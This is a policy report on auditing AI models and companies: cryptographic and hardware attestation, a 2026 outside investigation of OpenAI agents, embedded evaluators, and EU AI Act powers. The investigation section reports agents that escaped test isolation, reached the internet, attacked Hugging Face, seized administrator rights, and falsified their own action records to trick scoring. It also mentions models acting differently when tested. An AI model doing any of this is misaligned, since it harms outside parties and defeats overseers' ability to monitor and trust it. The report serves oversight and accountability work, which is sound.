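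The design assumes that attackers may intercept, alter or forge messages on the network. It also assumes that some attackers control the machine or have physical access to it, and may copy its memory, restore an earlier state or infer secrets from side effects such as timing. It is not meant to stop attackers from blocking messages, so a provider that hosts the machine could keep a failing score from reaching the public log. A regulator could set a deadline and treat a missing score as a failure.

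The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. The sealed environment produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Generating a million tokens for an audit would take one machine more than six days but cost only $58.

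That is about 48 times the cost of the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary matches the cost of an ordinary processor without the sealed environment. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in sealing to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary one. The largest models need several chips, and the GPUs they considered could not extend the seal across more than one.

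Compression also affects what the audit result means. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly. The uncompressed one answered 58.9%, partly because it could also take in longer texts. The design allows a provider to audit the compressed version and serve the full one. The signed statement proves that the compressed version came from the full one, but not that they behave alike, so a regulator should insist on testing the version that customers use.

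In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that broke the guarantees of widely used sealed processors. Intel and AMD replied that their protections were not designed to withstand attackers with physical access. A company renting computers from a large cloud service may accept that answer, because the cloud service has little reason to attack its customers. A regulator has more reason to worry if the provider owns the machine, because the provider has physical access and a motive to cheat. A provider that extracted the chip's signing key could forge a statement about a test that never took place, and the signature would still be valid.

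The regulator could require the provider to use a machine in someone else's data centre. The provider would then have to trust the host not to attack the machine and steal the model's weights.

### What a valid result leaves open

A valid proof establishes that a particular set of weights answered at least 90% of a particular set of questions correctly. An attestation establishes the same if the hardware is sound. Neither shows that the questions were a good test. If they omit the most dangerous requests, or the model behaves better when it detects a test, the provider can prove a score that is accurate but misleading.

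A proof of training does not show that the training records were accurate. ZKAudit can prove that a model learned from the committed photographs, but not that the provider labelled them correctly or had permission to use them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also warn that ZKAudit does not protect against poisoned data, which someone has altered to make the model misbehave. If training started from a public model, the proof does not cover the data used to train that model.

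A provider needs separate evidence that the model it serves to customers is the one that was audited. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* uses the term "deployment integrity gap" for the possibility that a provider commits to the audited model but runs a different one for customers. To close the gap, the provider must link customers' answers to the same commitment. Schnabl and colleagues do this by running the service in sealed hardware. With FlashProve, a provider could attach a proof to every reply, using more than 70 times the usual computation.

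Proving a random sample of replies would cost much less. The provider could record every question and answer in a chain of hashes, where each hash depends on all the earlier ones. This would prevent the provider from rewriting the record later. The regulator would then pick entries at random and demand proofs for them. Thirty replies would usually be enough to catch a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of requests, as with the 30 customer accounts. Even at 94 times the usual cost, proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the provider's computing bill.

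This scheme works only if some customers check that their own conversations appear in the chain, because the provider could otherwise leave out the suspicious ones. The provider must also serve answers that it can prove. If FlashProve's whole-number version disagrees with the original at about 7% of positions, and the disagreements are independent, a 100-token reply has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching throughout. The provider would have to serve the whole-number version or persuade the regulator to accept approximate matches. Solberg built a service that runs Sable's version directly. With 32 requests at a time, it generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard compressed model.

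The commitment, like a deposited copy, must cover more than the weights. Song's design also covers the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing among likely words. A regulator that cannot get any of this could instead use the statistical identity tests described earlier.

### Who must still be trusted

Customers and the public have to trust whoever wrote the test. If the questions are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether they are hard enough. An employee can also leak them to the provider, which would make the 90% score worthless even though the proof would remain valid. If the test's writer published a commitment to the test in advance, and the questions after retiring them, outsiders could at least check later what the model had to answer.

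Some proof systems also depend on a setup ceremony, in which participants combine secret random numbers to create shared settings. Anyone who knew all the secrets could forge proofs. One version of ZKAudit can use settings from a ceremony with more than 75 participants, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. Another version needs no ceremony, and neither do FlashProve and Sable, which build their proofs from hash functions.

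The checking software could contain errors that let false proofs through. Sable, for example, calculates with remainders after division by a number close to 2.1 billion, so a total that is wrong by exactly that number looks correct. The checker has to limit the size of every value to rule this out. FlashProve's developers had a computer verify the mathematics of their protocol, but Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the working code all match. A regulator would need its own experts to compare the three, or would have to rely on someone else's comparison.

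With sealed hardware, everyone must trust the company that makes it and holds its signing keys. In the Cambridge prototype that company was AWS, which would have a conflict of interest if the audited model were Amazon's own. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that a regulator can choose which maker's signature to trust. This makes it harder to fake a score but increases the risk of theft, because a flaw in any of the machines could expose both the model's weights and the test.

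## The outside investigation of OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

Cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware can establish which model produced an answer. But to learn why a company's systems did something nobody intended, or whether its staff missed the warnings, somebody has to read the company's internal records. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read some of its records.

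In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own using software tools. The test environment was meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, some reached the internet, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, and announced this the next day.

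### The terms

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, responded by urging companies to let independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. On 29 July, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

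METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the seven questions the team could answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to hide their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

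OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire audit at their lowest level to cost.

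OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and it used that right. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

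### What the return visits added

The original plan allowed two days on site, ending on 31 July. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. It said it had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Investigators can learn from such a selection what some attackers did, but not how many agents it leaves out. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

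On 3 August the investigators gave OpenAI a choice between supplying much broader data and accepting a report that spelled out what was missing. OpenAI chose the report, saying that collecting the data would take too long. It invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to work on the data it already had.

To measure the gap, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simpler search for every agent in the test whose transcript mentioned the main board, and invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August to read the results.

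This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. Many transcripts had small gaps or broke off early. Allowing for that, the investigators estimated they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

The third visit also changed the findings. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the team discovered only on its second-to-last day that agents had gone to great lengths to manipulate the records of their own actions, which an earlier search for deception had missed. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. Those the investigators found were all small, obvious trials, and they seemed aimed at the test's automatic scoring rather than at people. But a human investigator would read the same records. A report based on the two days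 OpenAI first offered would probably have left out the manipulation.

OpenAI deserves credit for confirming the gap and then filling most of it, but it was free to refuse, and it supplied the fuller data only at the third visit. An inspector with a legal right to the records could have asked for every relevant transcript on the first day.

### What still rested on OpenAI's word

The tracing test compared two sets of data, both from OpenAI. It would reveal a missing transcript if the agent's messages were still on the board, but not if someone had removed the messages too. The investigators saw no sign of this, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, but the investigators still had to trust the access OpenAI gave them because they could not verify it.

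The agents could also have changed or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. The investigators thought tampering unlikely but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had published a cryptographic commitment to the copy on 20 July, the investigators could have confirmed that nobody at the company had altered the copy since, but not that the agents had left the original board intact.

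The findings therefore differ in how much they depend on OpenAI:

| Finding | Main evidence | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Transcripts compared with messages | That OpenAI's two datasets are nearly complete |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI model's classification of the transcripts | The datasets and the model's judgement |
| Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | The agents' written reasoning | The datasets and the model's choice of passages |
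| The attack ended on 13 July | Transcripts and Hugging Face's own account | That two separate companies' records are right |
| The main model was a research model not intended for release | OpenAI's statement | OpenAI |
| Agents first gained administrator rights over the message board's software on 26 June | OpenAI's statement | OpenAI |

Three investigators had six days to examine transcripts that Semafor compared in length to about 10,000 novels. They could not read everything themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and had to rely on its judgement. This OpenAI model had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. People checked samples of its work and found serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear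 that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A regulator could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat the analysis, although the company would have to let that model read its confidential transcripts.

The model behind the other 95% or so of the agents was not available at all. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the test under different conditions, which weakens their answer to the question OpenAI had added. They concluded that the test did contribute, because many of its tasks were impossible and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The transcripts support that explanation, but the investigators could not test it by giving the same model only solvable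 tasks.

The most important omission for a regulator was OpenAI's own conduct. The company's technical report describes warnings before the attack. Agents were already leaving each other messages in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed some of these messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same kind of hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the software the agents were using. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

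METR and Redwood were not authorised to ask who saw those warnings or why testing resumed. They also did not see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August, so they could not check its claims against the evidence they had. OpenAI had brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but OpenAI chose that reviewer too. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. The investigators' report summarises those instructions.

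### How independent the investigation was

Much of the public criticism concerned these limits. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes commentators asking why the investigators had only six days, why OpenAI confined them to the attack on Hugging Face, and why the company had not halted the test when it first found the agents' message board. The agreement also omitted three questions that METR had proposed for such investigations the day before: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

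A more basic objection is that OpenAI supplied the data, could cut the text, and will decide whether to invite outsiders after the next incident. In a footnote, the investigators say they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage AI companies from bringing in outside researchers after serious incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's emphasis and tone, but they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been different.

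The investigators nevertheless call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI invited them in although California's duty to report AI incidents did not apply to the case at the time. The company gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' full reasoning while its own staff were still working out what had happened. The findings were unflattering and corrected the first public account. The Decoder, citing OpenAI, had reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. The transcripts showed that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. AI companies have since made agreements with embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with almost as much access as an employee.

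The report is a far better source on how the agents behaved than a company's account alone, because the investigators tested their data for gaps and published the results. It gives a regulator little evidence about whether OpenAI acted responsibly, since that question was outside its scope. The precedent is also fragile if it depends on companies being satisfied with what investigators write. Boeing's employees had a similar but more serious problem when they judged its aircraft, because Boeing also paid their salaries. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra said that the field needs agreed rules that are "enforced uniformly and fairly". If the law required companies to admit investigators after a serious incident, the investigators would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

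### Who could compel answers

METR and Redwood had no legal powers. In the United States, the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took up the case and could demand evidence, but neither routinely inspects AI laboratories.

Senators began by sending OpenAI letters. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it had been reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reported separate queries from members of both parties. A company can ignore a senator's letter, but a Senate committee can follow it with a subpoena. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures with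 a view to regulation.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that an official confirmed in September that the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating all three organisations. It also reports that the investigation started before the incident. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders for evidence. According to an unnamed source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

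With those demands, the FTC could get the records about warnings and decisions that METR and Redwood could not ask for. The demands came three months after the attack, though, and the FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, which may have little to do with why the agents broke into another company. OpenAI's staff will still do the searching for documents. But the FTC, unlike METR, can ask a court to enforce its demands, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime.

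## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigators first saw OpenAI's records more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. An embedded evaluator could have read those records in May, when the agents were already leaving each other messages. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host such evaluators, but on very different terms.

### From a three-week pilot to standing access

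*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI, traces the practice of embedding outside evaluators in AI companies to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An outsider with only API access could not have tested that system, because it monitors agents working inside the company.

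Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. The worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Risks depend on the company's controls and habits as well as on the model. Models also increasingly recognise tests. Embedding evaluators directly addresses the first two problems but helps less with the third, since a model may also recognise an embedded evaluator's test.

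On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators to check that it did. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised the evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same day.

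Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, control what they write, and have no other significant business with the company.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
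3. Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company cannot retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding does not depend on pleasing it.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Some signatories lead organisations that would do this work, so they stand to gain from it. But the first condition would cost evaluators money, because it rules out selling other services to the companies they examine.

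Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes these as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could meet that wording by hiring a firm to test its model through an API. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI's later agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's much stronger promise.

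### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied equipment and office space. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face, among others.

METR receives no payment from Anthropic for this work. The Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (凤凰网, 2026) says METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов quotes the publication terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories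 set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and each has a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers.
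- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, for six weeks from early December.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitors.
- **Goodfire**, which studies models' internals, will help OpenAI's researchers debug and monitor training.

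The table compares the forum's conditions with the terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI.

| | Forum's minimum conditions | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, serious incidents, training, deployment and safeguards | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
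| Systems and data | The same as senior staff who assess similar risks | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff on an approved list; talks with others require OpenAI's involvement |
| Duration | Not specified | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
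| Redaction | Only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Publication | Findings and evidence | METR's own reports, with no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |

Anthropic's announced terms come close to what both chief executives promised, but OpenAI's do not. Transluce, one of OpenAI's own evaluators, warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should at least show readers where the gaps are.

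Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about that model. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the same restriction would have kept most of METR and Redwood's findings from the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. The committee can therefore act on problems the public never hears about, but the public has to trust it to do so.

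The four organisations also differ in independence. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, although OpenAI must approve the people it sends. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should not count it as an independent audit.

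### What Apollo may publish from conversations

Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo could search the monitoring records and, if they showed the gap, publish the finding. If it had no access to that week's records, it would have to ask OpenAI for a signed attestation. This would be better evidence than the engineer's remark, because OpenAI would be accountable if it were false. But if OpenAI refused, readers would learn only that Apollo could not confirm something.

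There are good reasons for such a rule. Engineers can misremember or repeat rumours, and they may speak more openly if their remarks cannot go straight into a public report. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over claims that only its employees can support, which may include the most embarrassing ones.

Two other restrictions make the rule harsher. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance, which may deter employees with complaints about the company. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could often confirm what an employee said, so without them Apollo will need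 OpenAI's attestation more often.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting attestations about things evaluators learn informally. Apollo could show how well that process works by publishing how many attestations it requested, on which subjects, and how many OpenAI refused.

### Whether a limited start is worth having

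Von Arx thinks the evaluators' scopes are very narrow and says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

Apollo has complained too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) listed four areas of study: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said in December that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale doubt that Apollo will be able to reach a definite result. If Meinke's description is right, regulators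 could learn little from the pilot about internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began.

Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI chose credible partners and useful questions without being forced to. A narrow first contract can also expand. Anthropic's arrangement also began small, with one person from METR there for three weeks in March, but by October METR had six people there with much broader access. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships, and it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, though the two organizations have not settled the details.

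A limited pilot is better than none if readers do not treat it as evidence about what it left out. The risk is that OpenAI will say the pilots keep Altman's promise and go no further. The 2027 terms will show its intentions better than its statements about the first phase.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Anthropic, METR has worked on several reviews of the company's risk reports over the past year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, dated 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own, and that some people in the field called for new regulation.

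The public cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible reason, because evidence of how a company sped up its research could help a rival do the same. But Anthropic's right to redact covered any non-public information in this assessment, which is much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

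METR published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts might therefore interpret the redacted evidence differently, but they cannot see it.

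Readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's own account. They have good reasons to prefer METR, which takes no money from Anthropic and can publish without its approval. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and its staff now work in the company's offices. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks come to see employees almost as friends, which makes criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

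METR published its November assessment within weeks of its team moving in, too soon to tell whether capture will become a problem. Rotating the staff would reduce the risk. A second organisation could also examine the same unredacted evidence and publish its own conclusion, which would show whether the result depends on METR's judgement. The AI Evaluator Forum's second condition calls for this kind of public disagreement. OpenAI has admitted four organisations but given them different questions, so they will rarely be able to check one another's conclusions.

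Redactions could also expire, since details that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be of little use two years later. METR could publish a cryptographic commitment to its unredacted report now, so that once the full text is released, readers could confirm that nobody had changed it.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised. An evaluator could spend months inside a company, see everything an employee sees, and still publish only an impression. Chiodo argues that giving auditors a million documents is no more useful than giving them none, because nobody can work through them, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks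 evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Working inside a company can distort an evaluator's tests. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models, given the same tasks, tended to respond more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning, when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator working on a company laptop may look like an employee to the model. The evaluator should therefore repeat important tests under ordinary users' identities and compare the answers.

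Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting from a specific safety claim by the developer and trying to verify or falsify it. For example, an evaluator can test the claim "our monitors cover every agent" by listing the agents running on a given day and looking for each one in the monitoring records. One missing agent would disprove the claim. An evaluator asked to judge whether monitoring is "adequate" has no such test, and the company can dispute the answer indefinitely. But an evaluator who tests only the company's claims may miss a danger the company never considered, so evaluators should also spend some of their time on open-ended investigation.

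Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that any agreement on embedded evaluators has to answer, and recommend an answer to each:

1. **What do evaluators examine?** At a minimum, they examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are able to do, and whether its models are aligned.
2. **How do they gather information?** They use the company's systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees doing similar work. A company that refuses a request should tell them why.
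3. **How long do they stay?** They should be there continuously, because the models change quickly.
4. **When do they investigate?** A serious incident or major change should trigger a targeted investigation on top of the continuous work.
5. **What are the terms?** The two sides agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection.
6. **What do they publish?** They publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including recommendations the company has not acted on. The company has a narrow right to redact.
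7. **Who hears about unresolved problems?** A named senior employee is responsible for the response, and serious problems go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, the worst should go to the government if nobody else has dealt with them.

OpenAI's agreements fall short of these recommendations most clearly on duration and access. Charnock and colleagues accept shorter, repeated reviews where continuous assessment is not yet possible, but only as a temporary substitute. Evaluators who work among a company's staff may also come across trade secrets that have nothing to do with their work, so Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated projects, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

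### The comparison with resident inspectors

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Nuclear power plants also have resident inspectors. Both the examiners and the inspectors work for the government and don't need an invitation to get access.

The American nuclear rule that Charnock and colleagues cite, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, gives resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, subject to identification and safety checks. This makes something like Altman's promise a legal duty. The rule also forbids plant staff from announcing an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as an option for AI companies, but evaluators would struggle to make them when the company must approve their staff and access beforehand.

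The banking law they cite, 12 U.S.C. § 481, lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. An examiner who heard that a control had been switched off could formally ask the person responsible about it. Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or other proof before publishing the same claim. The bank's regulator could also order it to fix a serious problem, whereas METR and Apollo can only recommend a change or publicise the problem.

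Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are generally confidential, METR publishes its conclusions about Anthropic, though much of the evidence is missing. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so publication is its main source of influence. Redaction is therefore a bigger problem for METR than for a bank examiner, whose superiors can read the full report and act on it.

Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in a review that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. An AI regulator would need the will to act quickly on an evaluator's findings and technical staff who could understand them. But without legal powers, even a skilled evaluator can lose its access when the company's priorities change. Amodei has since proposed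 legislation that would require evaluators inside the leading AI companies.

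## The EU AI Act: a legal right to demand the model and its source code

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, but in the European Union a regulator can now demand comparable access. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives this power mainly to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, including software for hiring and lending.

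The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

### From documents to fines

The AI Office has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

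| Power | What triggers it | Who uses it | Does it confirm that the model supplied is the one in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request documents (Article 91) | The Commission needs information to assess compliance, or the act's scientific panel asks for it | The Commission, through the AI Office | No, because the provider writes the answers |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The documents are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | The AI Office, after consulting a board of member states, or experts the Commission appoints | Only if the evaluators check this separately |
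| Request measures (Article 93) | The provider breaks certain duties, or an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk | The Commission | No |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, including by refusing access or giving misleading information | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice | No, but it gives the provider a reason to be honest |

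The Commission may request the records providers must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), a copy of the legal text. If the AI Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model without requesting documents first. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert.

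*Article 92* of the EU AI Act, which covers evaluations, allows the Commission access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording left open whether a provider could offer an API and refuse everything else. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, largely settles the question. The Commission may demand access to the model's weights and the computers that host it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access may include everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

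When choosing experts, the Commission must consider under the same regulation whether they share owners, managers or staff with any provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. OpenAI, by contrast, chose who would investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, it can act before finishing an investigation or even formally opening a case that could lead to a fine. The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the act.

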